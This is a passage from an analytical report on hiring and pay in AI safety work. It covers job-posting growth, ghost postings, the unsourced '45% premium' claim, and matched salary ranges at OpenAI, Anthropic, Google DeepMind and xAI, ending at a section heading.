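80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on large global problems. Its article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%. According to the same article, postings rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new record in January 2025.

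The annual average can rise 67% from 2023 to 2024 even if the number of listings plateaued in 2024. For example, if the board listed 21 roles in January 2023, and the number climbed evenly to 105 by December and stayed there throughout 2024, the average would be 63 for 2023 and 105 for 2024, matching the published figures. All of the growth would have taken place in 2023, but the low early months would have pulled down that year's average.

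| Comparison in this invented series | Growth |
|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2024 | 400% |
| Average of 2023 to average of 2024 | 67% |
| December 2023 to December 2024 | 0% |

"Growth in a year" would be an accurate description of all three rows. LinkedIn's phrase "in the past year" doesn't show which kind of comparison it made, so the 91% could describe a boom that is still under way or one that ended months earlier.

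80,000 Hours lists only roles that it thinks can contribute to a career aimed at reducing the largest risks from AI, and it warns that deciding which roles to include is difficult and that its judgements are surely sometimes wrong. It also says that it has become better at adding jobs over the years, which would raise the number of listings even if the number of suitable jobs stayed the same. If the board found 60% of suitable jobs in 2023 and 80% in 2024 (both percentages are invented), a 67% rise in listings would mean that suitable jobs rose by only 25% (1.67 × 0.60/0.80 = 1.25).

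The organisation's priorities may also have affected the mix of jobs. Postings that asked for policy skills increased after mid-2023, about when 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Some of the increase was surely real, because governments were hiring more people for this work at the time, but staff may also have looked harder for openings in a career they had just ranked first. Non-profits posted the most jobs over the two years, although companies and governments each briefly overtook them in early 2024. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it may know the non-profit sector best and miss good roles elsewhere, because it is a non-profit with close ties to others.

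Most of the growth was in jobs for people with one to nine years of experience. The board had few entry-level or senior jobs, but employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with long experience and may not advertise those posts. In the year before the article, the board's staff saw safety-relevant postings fall at OpenAI and rise at Google DeepMind.

These figures can't confirm or contradict the 91% rise, because they end in January 2025, well before LinkedIn's twelve months began, and cover a hand-picked list that leans towards non-profits. The 2024 average works out at about 1,260 listings a year, so if LinkedIn's category is similarly narrow, it probably started from hundreds or a few thousand vacancies. A category that included compliance and child safety jobs at every employer could be many times larger.

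### From a posting to a hire

A job posting proves that an employer invited applications for the job described on a certain date. It is weaker evidence that the employer had the money to fill the job, and no evidence that anyone took it.

The 80,000 Hours board carried about 1,260 listings in 2024, while McAleese's headcount rose by roughly 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. That is more than five listings for each person added. Some listings were to replace people who had left, some were for security or policy jobs at organisations that McAleese didn't count, and some presumably led to no hire. The two sources don't show how many fell into each group.

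Some advertisements at the large developers stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small independent tracker of company job boards, lists 749 open jobs at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training", had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two. Half of new US postings disappear within 28 days, according to MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work*, an analysis by a maker of job-search tools.

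FirstIn suggests that a job stays open for months because hiring standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts the offer. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, it is at least as likely that one notice stays up while the company hires several people through it. The older safety notice dates from about June 2023, so it stayed up while OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and reorganised its safety work more than once. FirstIn's data don't show whether that notice led to many hires or none, because the tracker combines jobs that OpenAI filled with jobs that it withdrew in a single "filled or pulled" total, which stood at 55.

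The effect of standing advertisements on growth rates also depends on the method. A count of new postings includes the 2023 notice only in 2023, while a count of open postings includes it every month, however many people OpenAI hires through it. Slower hiring also raises a count of open postings, which can be mistaken for higher demand. If employers advertise the same number of jobs but take 60 days to fill each one instead of 45, the number open at any time rises by a third. Shapero has described conditions that could slow hiring. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes him on "a sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar", which makes it harder for recruiters to choose.

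The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 21,000 workplaces each month for its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which allows a rough comparison of vacancies and hires across the whole economy. The bureau counts an opening only if a specific position exists, the work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Its first estimates for August 2025 were 7.2 million openings and 5.1 million hires, or about 0.7 hires per opening. Burleigh reports that a year later there were 7.08 million openings and that monthly hires were close to their lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic.

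The survey counts openings on the last business day of the month but hires over the whole month, so a ratio of 0.7 hires per opening doesn't show that 30% of openings are fake. The ratio would be 0.7 with no fake openings if employers filled every one after 43 days, and about 2 if they took 15 days. A falling ratio can mean that employers have become slower, choosier or less serious about hiring. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it has no category for AI safety.

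### Ghost postings

Research on ghost postings is still limited. The main difficulty is that an advertisement doesn't show whether the employer intends to fill the job, so researchers have to infer this from other evidence.

In *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Job Now?* (2024), Hunter Ng used language models to classify what candidates wrote about their job applications on Glassdoor, a site where people review employers. He estimated that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs, with higher rates at large firms and in specialised industries. This method covers many employers and doesn't depend on their honesty. But candidates who never heard back may wrongly suspect that the job did not exist, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to write reviews, so the 21% is best read as an upper estimate.

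Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reached a similar figure from employers' hiring records. It classed between 18% and 22% of the jobs advertised through its platform in any given quarter as ghost jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report in January 2025. These records are better evidence than candidates' impressions of whether anyone got the job, but poor evidence of whether the employer meant to hire, since an honest search can also end without a hire. Greenhouse's customers are also not a random sample of employers.

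A higher number comes from Resume Builder, a careers website that surveyed 649 hiring managers in 2024. About 40% said their company had posted a fake job that year. The share of postings that were fake could be much lower, because a company with one fake advertisement among a hundred real ones counts the same as a company that posted only fake ones.

Even if a fifth of all postings are ghosts, it doesn't follow that a fifth of the growth is false. A steady share inflates the level of vacancies but has no effect on their growth rate. With a constant 20%, 100 real vacancies appear as 125 postings and 191 real vacancies as about 239, and both series rise by 91%. Growth is exaggerated only if the ghost share rises. If g₁ is the share in the first year and g₂ the share in the second, then:

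real growth factor = posted growth factor × (1 − g₂)/(1 − g₁)

| Ghost share, first year | Ghost share, second year | Posted growth | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 30% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 58% | 91% | 0% |

Ghost postings could explain some of LinkedIn's 91% rise but are very unlikely to explain all of it. For that, their share of postings would have to rise from 20% to 58% in a single year, and no study has found a change of that size. A change in what employers or LinkedIn call "AI safety" is a more serious possibility, because relabelling a few hundred jobs is enough to double the total in a small category.

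Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI safety postings are ghost postings, or whether that share is rising. Ng's higher rates for large firms and specialised industries might suggest that AI developers have a higher share than average, but safety teams are a tiny part of either group. The two old OpenAI notices are the closest thing to direct evidence, and they could equally reflect continuous hiring. LinkedIn is best placed to find out because it holds both the advertisements and the profiles of people who later list the job. It could publish the number of hires per AI safety posting for each of the past few years.

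## The claim that alignment specialists earn 45 percent more

Rising pay would be further evidence that employers are competing for AI safety staff. Salary guides, recruiters' articles and newsletters claim either that pay for safety and alignment specialists has risen 45% since 2023 or that these specialists earn 45% more than other AI engineers. The claim about rising pay is older and has no known data behind it. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show that specialists earn 45% more than other AI engineers.

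### Where the number came from

The earliest traceable version of the claim is from Rise, a company that sells payroll and contracting services to employers who hire abroad. Its 2025 report on AI salaries mentions a "45% salary increase for AI Safety and Alignment specialists since 2023". Rise gives no source for the figure and doesn't say how many people it covers, in which countries, who counts as a specialist, or whether it refers to salary alone or total compensation. Rise has processed more than $800 million in payments and could have used its own payroll records, but doesn't say it did. The report also promotes Rise's services, advising employers to hire quickly and in cheaper countries, with Rise handling the contracts.

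Other figures in the report are hard to reconcile. Rise says near the top that AI staff cost 28% more than "traditional tech roles", but near the end it puts their base salary only 5–20% above that of software engineers. It also says that specialised skills add 25–45% to pay, but its list of specialisms gives a premium of 25–40% for engineers who work on large language models and 20–35% for those who deploy and maintain AI systems (MLOps). The only 45% in the list is the growth figure for safety, so Rise may itself have been the first to treat that growth as a pay premium.

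The 45% figure may instead have come from the recruiter Acceler8 Talent. *AI Engineering Salary* (2026), a guide by ThirstySprout, which places AI engineers, credits it to a 2025–2026 guide by Acceler8. Either firm could have published the number first, or both could have taken it from someone else.

Some later publications copied the figure. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Systems Safety Manager*, a career guide, repeats the 45% increase and credits Rise's 2026 report. The newsletter AI Journal attributes it to an "AI Talent Salary Report" without naming the publisher, but many of the other figures it gives match Rise's, including about $58,000 for an AI engineer in Mexico. Catalitium's *The AI Skill Premium Index 2026* also gives 45% as growth since 2023, with no source beside the number.

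The 45% figure has stayed the same while the period it covers has become longer. ThirstySprout was still using "+45% since 2023" in July 2026. A 45% rise is about 20% a year from 2023 to 2025, but about 13% a year from 2023 to 2026. If anyone had measured safety pay again, the figure would probably have changed.

### How a pay rise became a premium

ThirstySprout lists "+45% since 2023" among premiums for specialised skills, next to 25–40% for work on language models. A reader could easily take both figures as comparisons with an ordinary AI engineer's pay, but "since 2023" means that the 45% is a change over time.

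AI Tech Connect's *AI Safety Alignment Pays 45% More* describes the 45% as coming on top of the 18.7% premium that AI engineers at staff level, a senior rank, earn over engineers outside AI. If both figures were right and applied to the same people, a staff-level alignment engineer would earn 72% more than a non-AI engineer of the same rank (1.187 × 1.45 ≈ 1.72). But another AI Tech Connect article, on engineers' pay, puts the premium for safety and alignment research at only 15–25% over a generalist AI engineer, and only "at target labs".

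The technology site ALGERIATECH (2026) calls the safety and alignment engineer a "45% pay premium role" and puts the pay 40–50% above that of an AI engineer at the same level. *The AI Salary premium*, from the recruitment firm Robert Walters, gives a single range for safety specialists and people who fine-tune language models, 25–45% above generalist machine learning engineers.

| Source | Figure | What it compares | Source credited |
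|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 45% | Safety pay in 2025 and in 2023 | None |
| AI Journal | 45% | Safety pay now and in 2023 | "AI Talent Salary Report" |
| Catalitium | 45% | Safety pay now and in 2023 | None beside the figure |
| Tech Jack Solutions | 45% | Safety pay now and in 2023 | Rise |
| ThirstySprout | 45% | Safety pay now and in 2023, in a list of premiums | Acceler8 Talent |
| AI Tech Connect | 45% | Safety specialists and other AI specialists | None in the summary |
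| ALGERIATECH | 40–50% | Safety engineers and AI engineers at the same level | The Interview Guys, Acceler8 Talent and others |
| Robert Walters | 25–45% | Safety and fine-tuning specialists and generalist engineers | None |

Sources also apply the 25–45% range to different groups of jobs. AI Journal applies it to language model engineers, MLOps specialists and safety staff. Robert Walters applies it first to fine-tuning and safety, then adds MLOps later in the same article. Another ALGERIATECH article attributes the range to Rise's 2026 report, among others, and applies it to fine-tuning and MLOps but not safety. Robert Walters doesn't cite Rise, so it may have arrived at the range independently, but a range given for three different groups of jobs is unlikely to be a measurement of any of them.

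Of these sources, only ALGERIATECH gives pay bands for both safety engineers and other AI engineers. At mid-level, it lists $180,000–$260,000 for safety engineers and $130,000–$190,000 for other AI engineers, a difference of 37–38%. At junior and senior levels, the difference is 38–47%. The article takes its bands from the hiring firm Second Talent and the data company JobsPikr, and describes them as approximate.

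ALGERIATECH bases the premium partly on a list of top-paying jobs by The Interview Guys, a careers website. The list appears to be *15 Highest Paying AI Jobs in 2026*, which doesn't include a safety or alignment engineer. The closest job is AI ethics officer, at $95,000–$135,000, which pays less than technical jobs, according to the site. The page mentions AI safety only as an emerging specialism that "will likely command premium salaries", which is a forecast and can't support a premium of 40–50% today. The page is also carelessly edited, with a "Key Takeaways" box about project managers.

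Other published premiums are much lower. The blog Valenx Press reports that safety engineers earn 22% more than ordinary machine learning engineers ($210,000 against $172,000), citing Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay. Another blog, AI Talent Report, puts safety engineers' pay 12% above that of machine learning research roles. Both sources are weak, but they explain their methods at least as specifically as the pages that give 45%.

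### Why growth is not a premium

A 45% rise in specialists' pay over time does not show that they earn 45% more than other engineers. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety specialists earned $150,000 in 2023 and other engineers earned $200,000. If the specialists' pay then rose 45%, to $217,500, and the other engineers' pay rose 15%, to $230,000, the specialists would still earn about 5% less.

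The general relationship is:

premium now = (1 + premium in 2023) × (1 + growth in safety pay) / (1 + growth in other pay) − 1

In the example, the premium in 2023 was −25%, so the formula gives 0.75 × 1.45 / 1.15 − 1, or about −5%. If the two groups had earned the same in 2023, the specialists would now have a premium of 26%. They would have a premium of 45% only if they had already earned 15% more in 2023. The 45% growth figure is therefore consistent with a large premium, a small one or none, depending on two numbers that Rise doesn't give.

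It is plausible that safety staff started from lower pay. Non-profits posted the most jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in 2023 and 2024, and they cannot offer shares.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose non-profits pay every safety specialist $100,000 and AI developers pay $300,000. If the developers' share of specialists grows from 30% to 66%, average pay rises 45%, from $160,000 to $232,000. Such a shift would be evidence that high-paying employers were hiring, but not that pay for the same work had risen. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the same people or jobs from year to year.

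### Exact salaries for jobs that hardly exist

Some websites give a median salary for almost any job title, but these figures may not supply the missing comparison. Orbyt's *AI Alignment Researcher Salary* (2026) puts the US median at $205,000, while a separate Orbyt page gives $160,000 for an "Alignment Researcher". The first figure is 28% higher, though it is hard to think of a difference between the two jobs. For very similar work, Orbyt gives $195,000 for an "AI Safety Researcher" and $185,000 for an "AI Safety Engineer". It last updated all four pages in April 2026.

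The "Alignment Researcher" page covers 81 cities, from San Jose at $223,000 to Jackson, Mississippi, at $123,000. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety staff worldwide in 2025. Even if they all lived in the US and were spread evenly across these cities, each city would have seven or eight, and they actually cluster around a few employers. Nobody could calculate a reliable median for most of these cities from actual salaries.

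A model can still produce a pay figure by taking the official wage for a large occupation and multiplying it by one factor for the job title and another for the city. Orbyt states that the baseline for its "Alignment Researcher" comes from occupation code 15-2051, data scientists. Suppose the official wage were $114,000 and the model assumed that alignment researchers earn 1.4 times as much (both numbers are invented). The national figure would be about $160,000. Orbyt's figure for Jackson is 77% of its national one, so the Jackson figure would be about $123,000. The result would be the same whether or not any alignment researchers worked in Jackson.

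Other numbers on the page also look like fixed percentages of $160,000. Remote workers earn $144,000, exactly 10% less, and staff at small start-ups earn $136,000, exactly 15% less. Skill in fine-tuning language models adds $22,400, exactly 14%. The most valuable skill on the "AI Safety Researcher" page adds $27,300, which is exactly 14% of that page's $195,000 median. Separate samples of real workers would be very unlikely to produce such round percentages.

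Orbyt lists real sources, including companies' filings, visa applications, official wage statistics and job advertisements from more than 50 platforms. These could well include some safety salaries. But the site gives no sample sizes, so a reader can't tell whether a figure rests on 200 salaries or two.

The results also contradict each other. In its quarterly report on AI pay, Orbyt gives AI safety engineers a national median total compensation of $465,000, two and a half times the $185,000 salary on its page for the job. The same report says their total compensation rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $410,000 in 2025, a 46% increase that could be mistaken for confirmation of Rise's number. But the "Alignment Researcher" page shows a rise of only 15% over the same two years. The report also describes pay for safety, governance and alignment roles as "comparable to core ML engineering", which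 would mean little or no premium. Orbyt invites journalists, researchers and AI systems to cite the report's data, so other sources may well present these figures as independent evidence.

### Premiums for AI skills in general

The better-documented pay premiums are for AI jobs in general. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports the largest, an average of 62% across 16 sectors. PwC used job advertisements from Lightcast, counted a posting as an AI job if it required at least one AI skill, and compared average advertised pay for AI and non-AI postings within each sector. Among the sectors PwC shows, the premium ranges from 16% in government to 118% in consumer markets.

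PwC compares all AI postings in a sector with all the others, so a machine learning engineer at a supermarket chain is in one group and the cashiers are in the other. That is probably why the premium is so high in consumer markets. PwC describes this as a comparison of "similar workers who differ only in whether they possess AI skills", such as two lawyers, but the two groups can also differ in occupation. PwC acknowledges that it doesn't control for education, experience or location either, so the 62% is a raw pay gap within sectors. Robert Walters repeats the figure and explains the premium as what AI skills earn compared with an "otherwise-identical peer". Like the 45%, the figure became a stronger claim when it was repeated.

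Lightcast's own premium is much lower, at 28%. Paoli and Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI is driving mass layoffs in tech, but it’s boosting salaries*, describe it as the premium for AI skills in jobs outside the technology sector, based on more than 1.3 billion postings, and mention no controls. The premium is worth nearly $18,000 a year, so the postings without AI skills must pay about $64,000 on average (18,000/0.28). The largest gains were in fields such as customer support, sales and manufacturing. This is useful evidence about a sales manager who learns to use AI, but almost none about an engineer who would earn $200,000 anyway. Rise also reports a 28% premium, but over technology jobs, which is a much more demanding comparison.

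PwC's 62% and Lightcast's 28% both come from Lightcast's job postings, so the choice of which jobs to compare probably matters at least as much as the data.

Levels.fyi's comparison matches similar workers most closely. It compares AI engineers with other software engineers of the same rank, which largely controls for occupation and seniority. According to AI Tech Connect, AI engineers at staff level earned 18.7% more in 2025, up from 15.8% in 2024. ThirstySprout reports that the premium at entry level fell from 10.7% to 6.2%. The data come from employees who choose to report their pay, mostly in San Francisco, Seattle and New York. Neither account mentions an adjustment for employer, so part of the 18.7% may arise because AI engineers more often work for companies that pay everyone well.

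PwC, Lightcast and Levels.fyi all group alignment engineers with other AI engineers, so none of their premiums measures how much safety work adds to pay. The published figures would be almost the same whether alignment engineers earned as much as other AI engineers or a third less, because there are so few of them.

### What advertised safety pay shows

The best public figures on safety pay come from job advertisements. Noon (2026), which sells recruiting software, published averages from the job board AIDevBoard as of 11 November 2026. The board had 9,862 AI listings, of which 3,829 stated pay. The 346 alignment and safety listings averaged $368,000, compared with $234,000 for all AI jobs. The raw gap is 57%, larger than the 45% in the headlines, and its date and sample size are known.

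The gap depends heavily on which jobs are in the comparison and on whether it uses averages or medians.

| Compared with | Listings with pay | Gap in average pay | Gap in median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI jobs | 3,829 | 57% | 65% |
| Language model jobs | 1,203 | 46% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 265 | 29% | 45% |
| Research | 300 | 25% | 41% |
| Pre-training | 84 | 19% | 38% |

The fairest comparisons in the table are with reinforcement learning and pre-training, two stages in making a model, because people in those jobs have skills close to an alignment engineer's and often work for the same companies. Alignment listings advertise clearly higher pay even than listings for those jobs. One cell in the table is exactly 45%, but the data are more than a year newer than Rise's report, so they can't be the source of its figure.

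Pay differences between employers probably explain much of the remaining premium. In September, Anthropic's listings on the board averaged $372,000, almost the same as alignment listings. If all 346 alignment jobs were at Anthropic, which they surely aren't, the safety premium would be about −1%. The more of them that are at Anthropic and companies that pay similarly well, the more the 57% reflects where safety staff work rather than what safety work earns. Seniority could also matter, since the board's listings average $268,000 for lead engineers and $155,000 for mid-level engineers.

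AIDevBoard's category also seems broad. If ads for alignment jobs list pay as often as ads for other AI jobs do, the board had about 890 alignment ads (346 × 9,862/3,829), more than the total number of technical safety staff McAleese counted in 2025. The field has grown since, and an ad can stay up for a long time, but the category probably includes many jobs that McAleese would leave out.

None of the sources on the 45% figure, including Noon, estimates an adjusted premium for safety work. A good start would be to use AIDevBoard's listings to compare alignment jobs with other technical jobs at the same employer, level and city. 346 listings should be enough to distinguish a 45% premium from none, if enough employers advertise both kinds of job.

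A survey could also ask employers what premium they pay safety engineers. Ravio, a pay data company, reports that among companies that pay more for AI skills, 42% add a premium to the base salary of the closest comparable role, so those companies already know how much they add.

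## What OpenAI and other AI developers offer safety staff compared with their other staff

The simplest fair way to test whether safety work pays more is to compare safety jobs with other technical jobs at the same company. A developer's wealth and location raise pay for all its staff, so they can't explain a gap between two of its teams. Differences in seniority still can, because one team may be hiring a manager while the other hires recent graduates.

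Outsiders can run this test because several US states make employers put salary ranges in job advertisements. California, where all four developers discussed below recruit, has required this of employers with at least 15 staff since January 2023. Washington and New York State have similar laws. The California rule covers only salary, so a company may leave out bonuses and shares, and it doesn't limit how wide the range can be.

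### Thinknum's averages for OpenAI

Thinknum, a company that sells hiring data to investors, compared the average advertised salaries of OpenAI's teams in *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, an undated analysis of 451 open jobs. New Product Explorations had the highest average, at $507,500, followed by Security at $407,500 and Safety Systems at $398,077. Thinknum concludes that OpenAI is "willing to pay a premium" for security and safety staff.

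Whether Safety Systems paid a premium depends on which staff it is compared with. Its average pay was about 22% below that of New Product Explorations and 2% below that of Security. Thinknum doesn't give an average for the whole company, but the highest average for any location was $337,777, in Seattle. If each job counts towards only one location, the average for all of OpenAI can't be above that, so Safety Systems must have paid at least 18% more than the company average.

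Thinknum is therefore right in a limited sense. But OpenAI's largest groups of vacancies include its go-to-market team, which sells its products, while Safety Systems advertises for researchers. An 18% gap between researchers and a group that includes sales staff is weak evidence about pay for safety work. Thinknum attributes the low average in Washington, DC ($262,500) to a different mix of jobs there, such as policy and government partnerships, but doesn't consider that the mix of jobs could also explain the differences between teams. It also doesn't adjust for seniority.

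The averages are probably also based on very few jobs. Thinknum doesn't publish the number of jobs for each team, but 13 jobs with a combined salary of $5,175,000 would average $398,077. If Thinknum used the midpoints of salary ranges given in whole thousands of dollars, 13 is the smallest number of jobs that could produce that average. The $507,500 average for New Product Explorations is round enough to have come from a single advertisement, so one unusually senior vacancy could have put that team at the top.

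### Matched advertisements at four developers

Individual job advertisements allow a closer comparison. The table below compares OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* with its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job on the team behind its reasoning models. It also compares Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) with its *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text.

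Google's safety job is *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), and its other job is *Research Engineer, Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026). Both xAI jobs are titled *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). The safety job is for Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and the other is for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

| Developer | Safety job | Salary range | Other job | Salary range | Safety midpoint relative to the other |
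|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment (undated) | $295,000–$500,000 | Reasoning (undated) | $295,000–$445,000 | +7% |
| Anthropic | Alignment (June 2026) | $350,000–$500,000 | Pretraining (about May 2026) | $350,000–$850,000 | −29% |
| Google | Safety and alignment (August 2026) | $174,000–$253,000 | Pretraining (April 2026) | $174,000–$252,000 | 0% |
| xAI | Imagine safety (June 2026) | $180,000–$440,000 | Post-training (April 2026) | $180,000–$600,000 | −21% |

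None of these pairs shows a premium near 45% for safety roles, and in two of them the safety role pays less. The minimum pay is the same within each pair, so the differences are all in the maximum, which few new hires are likely to get.

Google's two jobs are probably the most comparable pair, because Google sets pay ranges by role, level and location, and both jobs appear to be at the same level. The pretraining job requires five years of relevant experience and the safety job requires three, but their pay ranges differ by only $1,000 at the top.

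A difference in seniority can look like a premium for safety work, as two other Google advertisements show. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) offers $262,000–$365,000, while *Staff Research Engineer and Scientist, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) offers $207,000–$301,000. The midpoint for the safety job is 23% higher, but "senior staff" is one rank above "staff".

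Anthropic's gap is harder to interpret, but difficult working conditions probably explain little of it. The *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* job is on a team that works long days during model launches, may have to deal with problems at weekends and comes to the office five days a week. It pays $350,000–$850,000, but so does the ordinary pretraining job, whose listing includes none of these conditions.

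Seniority is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's alignment advertisement covers several ranks, since the experience it requires depends on the "internal job level". If the pretraining advertisement also covers several ranks, its $850,000 maximum may be for a rank that Anthropic isn't hiring for in alignment, and people of the same rank could earn the same on either team.

The gap also exists only for certain kinds of technical work. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), a job training the models that customers use, both listed a pay range of $350,000–$500,000. Anthropic has also advertised a reinforcement learning job that starts at $500,000, the top of the alignment range. Alignment staff therefore seem to be paid like post-training staff, while the best-paid pretraining and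 reinforcement learning staff earn more than either.

At xAI too, whether safety jobs pay less depends on which jobs they are compared with. xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher*, a safety and alignment job from July 2025, had a pay range of $180,000–$440,000, and xAI gives the same range for a pretraining job. The safety job trails in the table only because the post-training job has a higher maximum. The top of the safety job's range is also more than twice the bottom, so the range gives little idea of what a particular candidate would be offered.

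OpenAI's pair is the only one in which the safety job clearly pays more, but the company's other advertisements don't support a general premium for safety work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) lists a range of $295,000–$445,000, the same as the reasoning job. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* lists the same range for a team that builds AI systems to carry out OpenAI's own research.

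Two more pairs of safety and non-safety jobs have identical pay ranges. In January 2026, OpenAI offered $310,000–$460,000 for both *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), a job studying catastrophic risks, and *Research Engineer, AI for Science* (2026). It offers $380,000–$500,000 for both *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and a research job called "Personal AGI". The simplest explanation is that OpenAI has a few standard ranges for researchers and uses them for both safety and other work.

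That would also account for Thinknum's figure. The midpoints for the reasoning, science and Personal AGI jobs are $370,000, $385,000 and $440,000, which average about $398,000, almost exactly what Thinknum found for Safety Systems. The closeness is partly luck, because the advertisements have different dates, but it shows that OpenAI could reach that average just by paying safety researchers the same as other researchers.

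### How much the ranges move

Alignment jobs haven't always had the higher maximum pay at OpenAI. A December 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment* listed a pay range of $295,000–$440,000. Three months earlier, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* (2025), for the team that built ChatGPT's agent, had offered up to $530,000. The midpoint of the alignment range was 11% lower than that of the other job.

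Anthropic's ranges have moved even more.

| Copy of the alignment advertisement | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 | $440,000 |
| January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $327,500 |
| March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |

The first row comes from *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* and the second from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Posted ranges are a poor measure of pay rises. Depending on the starting point, alignment pay seems to have risen 30% in two months or fallen 3% since 2024. Anthropic probably changed which ranks the advertisement covered, since it is unlikely to have cut salaries by a quarter and then restored them.

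The ranking of the two teams by pay changed less. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listing had a pay range of $340,000–$425,000, so the midpoint for alignment was already 14% lower.

The best-known senior safety vacancy is OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, which the company advertised in December 2025 at $555,000 plus shares. That is $55,000 more than the maximum for OpenAI's alignment researchers, but well below the $850,000 maximum for a pretraining engineer at Anthropic. Because the job is so senior, its salary doesn't show what OpenAI pays safety staff in general.

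### Why alignment looks better paid across the market

The AIDevBoard averages that Noon reports seem to contradict these comparisons. They are $368,000 for alignment, $308,000 for pretraining and $234,000 for all AI jobs. Alignment therefore pays $60,000 more than pretraining on the board, but it pays the same as pretraining at Google and less at Anthropic.

Both results can be true if a larger share of the alignment jobs are at high-paying companies. The next table combines the real midpoints for Anthropic and Google with made-up shares of listings at each company.

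| | Alignment | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint at Anthropic | $425,000 | $600,000 |
| Midpoint at Google | $213,500 | $213,000 |
| Share of listings at Anthropic (invented) | 90% | 30% |
| Average of all listings | $403,850 | $329,100 |

Alignment jobs pay 23% more overall, but much less at Anthropic and only $500 more at Google, a kind of reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The gap between alignment and all AI jobs could arise in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that some companies pay all their technical staff $380,000 and the others pay all of theirs $200,000. If the higher-paying companies post 93.3% of alignment jobs, 60% of pretraining jobs and 19% of all AI jobs, average pay is about $368,000 for alignment, $308,000 for pretraining and $234,000 for all AI jobs. These averages match Noon's three figures, even though no company in the example pays extra for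 safety work.

AIDevBoard's mix of employers isn't public, but high payers seem to be common among its alignment listings. The top quarter of those listings pay $425,000 or more, which is the midpoint of Anthropic's alignment range. Anthropic also pays far more than the typical employer for the same kind of job. Its alignment range starts at $350,000, while the median for research engineers on another job board, Fast AI Jobs, is $300,000.

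Alignment jobs are also mostly research jobs, which pay well in any part of AI. Pave's *Five Jobs of the Future Riding the AI Boom* (2026), which uses pay records from more than 9,000 companies, found that AI engineers, who build products with existing models, earn a median base salary 19.9% below that of AI research scientists at equivalent job levels. A comparison between alignment jobs and all AI jobs includes some of this gap, which applies whether or not the researchers work on safety.

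Job boards can also record pay wrongly. On Fast AI Jobs, the heading of Anthropic's alignment advertisement gives the salary as $350,000 to $350,000, but the text below it goes up to $500,000. A researcher who collected only the headings would record pay $75,000 below the midpoint of the advertised range. Average pay is also unstable in small categories. Noon's average for pretraining jobs fell from about $329,000 to $308,000 between September and November 2026, but the later figure covers only 84 listings, so the fall could easily reflect a change in which companies were hiring.

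### Shares and rival offers

Salary may be only about half of what a researcher at a frontier developer earns. OpenAI also offers shares and, for some staff, performance bonuses. Google's alignment job comes with shares and a target bonus of 15%, or about $32,000 at the midpoint of the salary range. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job also includes shares. None of the three companies states the value of the shares in its job advertisements.

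According to Noon, total compensation at technology companies is often 1.5 to 2.5 times base salary, so a researcher with a $400,000 salary would earn $600,000 to $1 million in total. If OpenAI gave its safety researchers packages near the bottom of that range and its reasoning researchers packages near the top, the safety researchers would earn about 40% less despite identical advertised salaries. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but salary ranges alone can't rule it out.

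The largest reported offers have gone to people who make models more capable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this, and Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate. But The New York Times reported later that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, had accepted a package from Meta worth about $250 million over four years.

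No offer of that size to a safety researcher seems to be public. A few such packages are almost no evidence of typical pay, but they can raise the average a great deal. Deitke's package is about $62 million a year if spread evenly over four years. Adding one person with that income to a group of 99 who earn $1 million each would raise the group's average to about $1.6 million and leave the median unchanged.

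Rival offers probably affect more people through the raises employers give to keep staff. These raises often come as extra shares, which a job advertisement would not show. If capabilities researchers get more outside offers, their total pay could grow faster than safety researchers' pay while the posted ranges stay the same. But many alignment researchers also know how to train large models with reinforcement learning, so a rival could hire them for capabilities work, and their employer has to take that into account.

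### Whether people accept less to work on safety

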